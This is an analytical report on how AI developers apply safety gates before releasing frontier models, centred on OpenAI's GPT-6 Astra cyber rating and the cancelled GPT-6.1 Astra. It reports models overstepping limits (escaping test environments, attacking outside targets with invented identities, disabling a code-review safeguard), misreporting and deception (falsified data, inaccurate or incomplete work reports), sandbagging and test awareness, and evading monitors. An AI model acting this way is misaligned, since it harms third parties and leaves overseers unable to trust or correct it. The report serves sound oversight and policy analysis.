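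Anthropic described this limit as preliminary and expected people to find new jailbreaks after release. It thus released the model with safeguards it considered adequate and continued to improve them in parallel.

The episode is good evidence that a gate can work when tests are inconclusive, but it helped that Anthropic had prepared. The company could respond to the uncertainty by applying the next level of safeguards because they were ready. If they had been a year from completion, the same test results would have meant a long delay, and Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

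### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen people

A model reaches Anthropic's lower AI-research threshold if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set scores on benchmark tasks as a simple way to rule this out for models that fell below them. In February 2026 it found that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", meaning that it scored too high for them to help rule out the threshold.

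Three teams, covering biology, cyberattacks and AI research, examined Opus 4.6 and wrote a report. A fourth, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticized the report, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. The AI research assessment relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at Anthropic, even with the better tools and techniques likely to arrive soon. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold.

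There is a sound argument for this conclusion. A junior researcher has to pursue a project for weeks, notice when it is going wrong and work with other people, and a model can do well on short tasks without being able to do any of that. Employees who have worked with the model are also well placed to see where it fails. But they work for a company that wanted to release it, and only 16 were surveyed. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and 17 percent of all staff thought the model could do the job, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 thought so. So the survey could be unanimous even if a fair number of staff disagreed. Anthropic itself called assessments of this kind difficult and subjective.

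Anthropic dealt with the problem by acting as though the model might have crossed the AI-research threshold. After the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard that threshold would require. It published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10. The model already had ASL-3 security, the threshold's other main requirement. By then, whether the sixteen employees were right made little difference to this gate, because finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have required hardly anything more.

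In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model. This worry is more serious for biology than for AI research. Anthropic also judged Opus 4.6 to be below its higher weapons threshold, and warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". If Anthropic had failed to rule out the weapons threshold, it could not simply have applied the next level of safeguards, because its policy had not yet specified them.

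### The cyber alert on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's alerts are meant to give the company time to avoid that position. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1, a Critical Capability Level that concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones in a test of autonomous hacking. On a broader benchmark, it solved 4 of 12 hard problems. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, and that later models might reach the level "in the foreseeable future".

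The alert triggered a response plan for Google to test models more often and speed up work on safeguards, but it did not block the release. For an updated version in May, Google repeated some of the cyber tests and again found the model below the critical level.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyber benchmark but none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. Google placed it above the alert level but below the critical level, and kept safeguards in place as a precaution. To interpret such scores, the company had earlier studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, broken each into steps, and asked experts what each step had cost and how much AI might reduce that cost. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the next model was even better at cyber tasks but was again placed between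 the two levels in February 2026.

As Google intended, the alert came before the critical level and prompted work on safeguards. But once several models in a row are above the alert, it no longer shows how much of the safety margin is left. Only new, harder tests can show that, and Google had to introduce them. By October 2026, Google was also staging its releases. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the model went first to trusted cyber defenders, without the usual cyber restrictions, and that Google planned to offer it to developers, businesses and consumers later.

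In biology, by contrast, Google's verdict became milder. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the critical level for weapons, but it concluded after further analysis that the model had not. In September 2025 it revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm in the real world. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it matched or beat Deep Think on the biology benchmarks that Google discussed. The new method may well be more accurate, since a model that saves time on a literature search does not necessarily help someone build a working weapon. Even so, the verdict became milder largely because Google had changed how it judged models.

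### What a stricter or looser test does

Suppose that developers build 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. A test with a strict pass mark catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. With a looser pass mark, it catches only 50 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags only 2 percent of the safe ones.

| Out of 1,000 models | Strict test | Looser test |
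|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 80 | 50 |
| Safe models blocked by mistake | 90 | 18 |
| All models blocked | 170 (17%) | 68 (6.8%) |
| Models released | 830 | 932 |
| Dangerous models released | 20 (2.4% of releases) | 50 (5.4% of releases) |

The share of released models that are dangerous is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)], where *p* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. For the strict test, this is 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4 percent.

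People inside a company could easily come to prefer the looser test. More than half of the models that the strict test blocks are safe, and staff and customers notice each of these mistaken delays. The 30 extra dangerous models that the looser test lets through look like ordinary successful releases until someone misuses them. Impatience with the strict test would be greater if dangerous models were rarer. With 10 dangerous models in 1,000, the strict test would block 107 models, 99 of them safe.

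The looser test spares 72 safe models from delay but releases 30 more dangerous ones, so it is better only if releasing a dangerous model does less than 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. That might be true of a model that writes convincing spam, but almost certainly not of one that could help start a pandemic. A company can also reduce the harm from false alarms. When tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, Anthropic could release it with stronger filters instead of shelving it. A strict test is easier to justify for a developer with that option.

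Nobody knows the values of *p*, *s* and *f* for today's models, because there is no set of models known to be dangerous on which to try out a test. A developer can therefore loosen its test without realizing it. If testers elicit a model's capabilities poorly, the share of dangerous models they catch may fall from 80 percent to 50 percent while the written threshold stays the same.

### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

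Testers usually do much less with a model than users will after release. Many more people will try the model, with tools that may not have existed during the tests. A thief who has the weights can also train the model further on the dangerous task. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that at least one developer had tested a helpful-only model but did not mention this kind of training in its published tests.

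More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing only around the start of October 2026, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests while they run. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with less internet access may also show less of what it could do for an attacker.

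Testing time is also short. The laboratory trial that Google considered when assessing Gemini 3 Pro had used older models. Google ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only a limited check on the final one. The outside testers also used an earlier version. This is reasonable if the earlier and final versions are nearly the same, as Google's general capability tests suggested. But if a developer keeps improving a model until just before release, its most thorough evidence will be about a slightly different model.

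Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, could influence its own results this way, but said it had found no sign of dangerous aims. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this reasoning circular. The objection is fair for Anthropic's own tests, but Anthropic also had the AI Security Institute test the model, and outside testers are less exposed to this problem.

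OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI reported in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users.

A model can also suspect a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of such suspicion in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to awareness of a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while other evaluations changed little. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The company also offered a more innocent explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test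 may be part of how the model recognizes a suspicious request.

For most gates, the more important question is whether a model would deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A model that behaves well during a conduct test may still reveal everything it knows about virology, but if it held that knowledge back, a developer could wrongly rule out a real danger. Anthropic looked for such underperformance in Opus 4.6, and Google's report on Argon addresses it in the weapons assessment.

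More realistic tests can help, because a model may suspect a test if a tool gives implausible answers or the data are inconsistent. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. A model has less reason to suspect a test when staff give it real work, but the company gets this evidence only after it has started using the model internally. Monitoring may also become less reliable, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

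## OpenAI's Astra: one gate from first warning to release

Before Astra, OpenAI had never had to use its Preparedness Framework's strictest gate, which can halt both the development and release of a Critical model. The company first warned on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it released the model 27 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
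|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Extra safeguards during development, for a model forecast to reach Critical | Reported that it could not rule out Critical ability; paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | As on August 7 | Described a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest planned run, stricter isolation and wider monitoring |
| August 28 | As on August 7 | Restarted the large run |
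| September 1 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, in the judgment of OpenAI's leadership | Released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

### The first warning

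After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it had finished measuring the model. OpenAI was moving its tests into more isolated environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening protection of the model's weights. It had begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements had to stop until it did.

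In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". But Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. The company had good reason to tighten security whatever Astra's tests showed.

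In August, OpenAI continued the development work on Astra that met its new controls, which it described as a way for further development to happen safely. It could defend this by pointing out that Astra had no formal rating yet. For a model that is only "forecasted" to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards and does not mention a halt. That is a fair reading, but it gives developers a reason to delay finding out whether a model is Critical, because they must stop work once they know that it is. Anthropic's former rule avoided this problem by treating a model in doubt as having crossed the threshold.

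### The pause and the hold

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

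The gate had less to do with the two-week pause than the timing suggests. OpenAI explained in its September 1 post that the pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test in July. Astra was not involved. The accident led OpenAI to stop the training, and it might have done so even if its framework had no Critical threshold. The reason for the longer hold is less clear, because OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra in its August post as grounds for slowing down.

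OpenAI also took other measures in direct response to the suspicion about Astra. It required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this to all of the model's tool use. Automated detectors pass anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive detectors, and the most serious alerts go to staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

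OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored, though this varied widely by type of work. Work with Astra also had to meet the company's strictest isolation rules, meant to prevent a single security failure from giving a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to meet these rules. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new isolated environments first.

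On August 28, the company restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Ten days earlier, it had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. When it announced the restart, it said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not identify the evidence of alignment that had persuaded it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

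OpenAI used automated tests and long trials supervised by experts to decide whether Astra met the definition of Critical. A model can meet that definition by breaking into many well-defended systems unaided.

The automated scores were high but hard to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this may be partly because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. On another benchmark, ExploitGym,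 it scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The supervised trials were closer to the definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and asked it to break in. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which Astra produced in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

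OpenAI also tested Astra on software similar to what it uses to contain models on its own computers. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol. Those programs are only an outer layer of OpenAI's defenses, but the result helps explain why the company wanted protection during development as well as at release.

The outside security company Irregular found a large improvement but fewer signs of Critical ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38 percent), compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. According to the system card, Irregular saw Astra find unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

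OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra was only High and so avoid the stricter gate. Its own experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system, and the definition calls for "many" such systems. OpenAI didn't make this argument, which is the best evidence that it applied the threshold in good faith.

By then, however, accepting the label had few consequences for OpenAI, because the post that rated Astra Critical also announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly held Astra back under the rule for models with a confirmed rating. Most of the delay came while the company was still unsure whether Astra was Critical.

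### The safeguards and their tests

OpenAI had to prevent people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and prevent the model from carrying out an attack that nobody had asked for.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, used automated filters, and limited who could use its strongest abilities. In a test with jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of dangerous cyber requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. That left about one attempt in twelve for the other safeguards to stop. OpenAI attacked the whole system with automated red-teaming, one part of which used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on a single A100-class chip. The red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI added defenses against them. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards. Unlike ordinary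 attackers, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

The limits on access made the largest difference to what users could do. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for vetted organizations and people who defend computer systems. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test requests for a small working attack, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With the settings for the Daybreak Blue tier, it completed 92 percent. At launch, OpenAI released the model to the public but limited its most dangerous skill, giving access for advanced security work only to a small group of testers. It planned to open Daybreak Blue afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that these limits would block some legitimate work by agencies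 and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

The evidence that Astra would not start an attack by itself was mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and added a second, forbidden target that a model could attack to get the answer without solving the task. Sol attacked that target 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also used a simulation to have both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live, then tried to use the exception it had made.

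Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result in another simulation, where it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra went outside the task and attacked suppliers of open-source software, sometimes inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra launched such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. Every system was simulated, so nobody was harmed. Astra often suspected that the systems were simulated, and it might behave better if it believed the targets were real, but AISI did not yet know how much this suspicion had affected Astra's actions. On September 28, over three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra had attacked targets outside the task more often than earlier OpenAI models.

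That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. Both could be true if Astra obeys explicit limits better than Sol but oversteps more often when limits are unclear. AISI's two conditions fit that explanation, since stating the rule explicitly removed nearly all of the attacks. The explanation is little reassurance for a public release, though, because millions of users will not write careful rules for their agents.

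Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at one high reasoning setting, 41 percent of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

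OpenAI's second safeguard was to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions after release, as it did internally. The monitor can stop an agent, but OpenAI warned that it may miss misbehavior or act only after some harm is done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also acknowledged that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade them when told to.

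### Whether the gate held

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak on September 3. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI later cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had passed the release gate.

The gate did make OpenAI do expensive work before release. The company interrupted research, paid for large-scale monitoring and kept most customers from using an ability that many would have paid for. It also added a smaller internal gate, which required a new Astra model to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely for coding. OpenAI says it delayed parts of both development and release, but its posts give no original release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay.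 No one can separate the effect of the threshold from that of the Hugging Face break-in either, because the break-in would have pushed any company toward better isolation and monitoring.

A short delay, such as OpenAI's four weeks, can mean that a company prepared well. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened its misuse safeguards with each release after that. Anthropic had similarly prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before Claude Opus 4 needed them.

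The more serious objection is that OpenAI judged the result itself. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank that wants an independent registry of AI capabilities, credited OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well", including facts against its own interest, but complained that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. Its staff wrote a confidential report on them, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership, which appoints that group, decided they were sufficient.

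Outsiders did a good deal of testing, and OpenAI published results that embarrassed it. But the framework leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the testers could block the release. Apollo had too little time to reach a firm conclusion. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring when working as an agent. The red-teaming companies examined the misuse safeguards more closely, but judged success by criteria OpenAI had set.

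OpenAI was also still working out what the gate required while Astra's release was pending. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, eleven days after the first warning, it still described that update as future work. In its September 1 post, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from mounting the most serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. These goals are sensible, but OpenAI set no pass marks for them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a worse result than AISI's 12 percent would have stopped the release.

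The lack of a pass mark matters more for harm that the model might do unprompted than for misuse. OpenAI had months of experience with misuse, four outside teams had failed to break the safeguards, and most users could not get the most dangerous help at all. Unprompted harm was the newer problem and had just caused a real break-in, and the outside evidence on it was the weakest. OpenAI could have kept Astra within Daybreak until AISI had finished its tests, but the framework did not require it to wait.

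## Which releases have been cancelled, withheld or delayed

At least once, a bad test result has stopped a company from releasing an AI model. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model had become worse at reporting honestly on its own work and at keeping to what users had authorized. But the standard the model failed is not a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the other well-known cases, the company either released the model after a delay or held it back without a clear written rule requiring it to.

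It matters who or what stopped a release, because managers who hold back one model voluntarily can still release the next. It also matters whether a test changed the decision, since a company that would have waited anyway has not shown that its tests can stop a release. Waiting a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a finished product.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex after the model failed safety tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was built to do harder tasks with less human help. In testing, it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less lazy but "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms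 of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work.

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond a request without checking back for further directions. This may be the other side of the improvement that Jain described. A persistent agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it instead of giving up and telling the user, as a lazy one would, and this may involve a password or system that the user never meant it to touch. The dishonesty makes this worse, because most users learn what an agent did from its report, and if the report omits the use of a password, nobody knows to correct the agent or change the password.

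Test results clearly caused the decision. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for each failing (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It is less clear whether OpenAI compared the model's results with a fixed score or with the predecessor's. A rule that each model must be at least as honest as the last one would prevent a slow decline, but it would be adequate only if the last one was honest enough. GPT-6 Astra is a doubtful baseline because Britain's AI Security Institute saw it attack targets outside its task in 12 percent of simulated runs.

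News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only delayed it. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay and attributed it to concerns that the company's researchers had voiced. Both descriptions are partly true. According to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, OpenAI gave up on releasing that version but planned to use the same base model for further research. A base model is what a developer has after the main training run, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves.

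Even so, OpenAI went further than it had with GPT-6 Astra. When it slowed work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

### The standard it failed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for honesty or for staying within a task. OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable and severe, that people could not cause with older tools, and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. A coding agent that changes the wrong file and hides the fact does far less harm than the mass deaths or enormous economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe.

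According to a footnote in the framework, OpenAI's other safety work covers many lesser harms, and the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet is probably part of that work. OpenAI divided the GPT-6 Astra system card in a similar way, putting its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users in a chapter on alignment, separate from the chapter on preparedness.

The written gate could still have blocked the model. The framework lists deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards. If a model with that tendency is also High or Critical in one of the three main areas, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would work despite the tendency. The framework also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any such model. GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and its successor very likely would have been too. A model that can break into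 well-defended systems and doesn't keep to its instructions is a cyber risk even if no criminal ever uses it. OpenAI could have made this argument, but Jain spoke only of a "bar" and did not cite the framework.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework sorts models into three tiers by how autonomous they are, how well they can deceive and whether they could take unauthorized action. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI may not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

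But these tiers mostly describe what a model is able to do, while Jain's complaint was about what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do. A model reaches the middle tier, for example, if it does the work of a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A model that often misleads users could still belong in a low tier if it does so clumsily. OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and expects they may change substantially.

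The cancellation therefore looks like a decision that managers made outside any published gate. OpenAI's current framework, written in April 2025, has no threshold for agents that exceed their authority, and deciding outside it let managers act on the problem without waiting for a new version. But they could also have released the model without breaking a published threshold. OpenAI already runs the relevant tests before each launch, so it could turn its bar into a gate by publishing the scores at which it would refuse to release a model.

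### What GPT-6.2 Astra changed

OpenAI soon released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after Astra's planned launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. OpenAI also went ahead with another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers Terra and includes tests of respecting warnings and not deceiving users.

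GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have fixed only some of the earlier problems. According to OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of its work as an agent, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. For example, suppose a user asks for a program that passes ten checks and the model can't get one of them to run. If it reports that the program is finished without mentioning that check, the user may put faulty software to use.

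OpenAI therefore released a model that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect, less than two months after cancelling another for a similar reason. The two decisions would be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or if OpenAI considers a false account more serious than an incomplete one. The company may instead have become more tolerant as the wait grew longer. Jain's statement contained no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot use it to distinguish between these explanations.

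The similar scores may also hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that tests will become more misleading over time while models' tasks become more demanding, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is falling behind. The worry is reasonable, though a decline has not been proven. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, and it notices more often than its predecessor did, it could match the predecessor's score while behaving worse with real users.

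OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and other safeguards. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it had released outside the company. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this. With this rating, the gates in the Preparedness Framework applied to the model in all three areas, and it passed them.

### Models that Anthropic and Google held back

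In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organizations that could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer equally capable models once it had better safeguards. Anthropic was concerned that the public might misuse the model, whereas OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed tests in which the model behaved badly even with well-meaning users.

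Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably didn't require this. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its replacement in February relied mainly on published goals. If it didn't, Anthropic's managers deserve credit for imposing a stricter limit than their written policy did. But an outsider could have predicted little from the policy. Someone who read version 2.2 would have expected a biological threshold to stop a release long before hacking ability did.

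The restriction was also less complete than a cancellation, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos from the start and any of them could have misused it or let someone steal their access. OpenAI made a similar compromise with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two releases. This compromise makes good sense for cyber risks, because defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers find them. It would do much less against biological weapons, because hospitals can't prepare for a new disease in a few months the way a company can patch its software.

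On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of all new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also announced a delay in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and said he hoped to formalize them over time. The pause works as a gate because it forbids a step until a safety condition is met. But Anthropic's leaders created it for the occasion and can decide for themselves when the filters are good enough.

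In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has so far shown that it is sometimes willing to do this. Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Such evaluators could at least report whether the filters had improved before the pause ended.

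Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a much weaker case. It was open only to selected users in late October 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first among the models it had measured. Restricted access does not by itself show that a model failed a safety test, because developers also limit access when they are short of computing power or want a few customers to find faults before a wider release. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders first, so a security motive is plausible for Carbon too, but it isn't established.

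In 2025, tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out a dangerous ability, but Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready and launched the model with them, so it does not count as a stopped release.

### Earlier delays at OpenAI

OpenAI twice postponed its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. In June 2025, chief executive Sam Altman delayed it, citing an unexpected research result. On July 11, with the launch due the following week, he delayed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Altman said this was because OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them. The company released them as gpt-oss on August 5, so the safety delay lasted about three weeks.

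OpenAI delayed this release while it waited for test results, so no result caused the delay. To find out what a malicious user could do with the weights, its researchers trained the larger version of the model further on biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The Preparedness Framework contributed to the delay because it requires tests of dangerous abilities before deployment. It doesn't specify how long they should take, and OpenAI's managers decided that the time set aside was too short. Gates probably delay releases for testing more often than they cancel them. Such delays are valuable because a company that keeps its launch date even when its tests are unfinished will sometimes release a model without knowing what it can do.

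OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by almost nine months in 2019, although no written gate required it to. In February, it announced that the model could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full one. Its staff had read the model's output and feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam or abuse on a large scale. They relied on their own judgment rather than a test with a set pass mark. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

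OpenAI later presented its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former policy head, accused it of "rewriting history". Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one.

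Brundage's argument is stronger. The absence of serious misuse by November showed that the danger was small, but OpenAI could not have known that in February, and releasing the smaller versions helped it find out. However, OpenAI had not said in advance what evidence would lead it to publish or withhold the next version, so critics could not tell whether it was learning from each stage or just waiting. The later frameworks tried to correct this weakness.

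### What outsiders cannot see

A list of public cases misses any release that a company stopped before anyone outside knew about it. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. If nobody had told the newspaper, customers might have noticed only that OpenAI skipped from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

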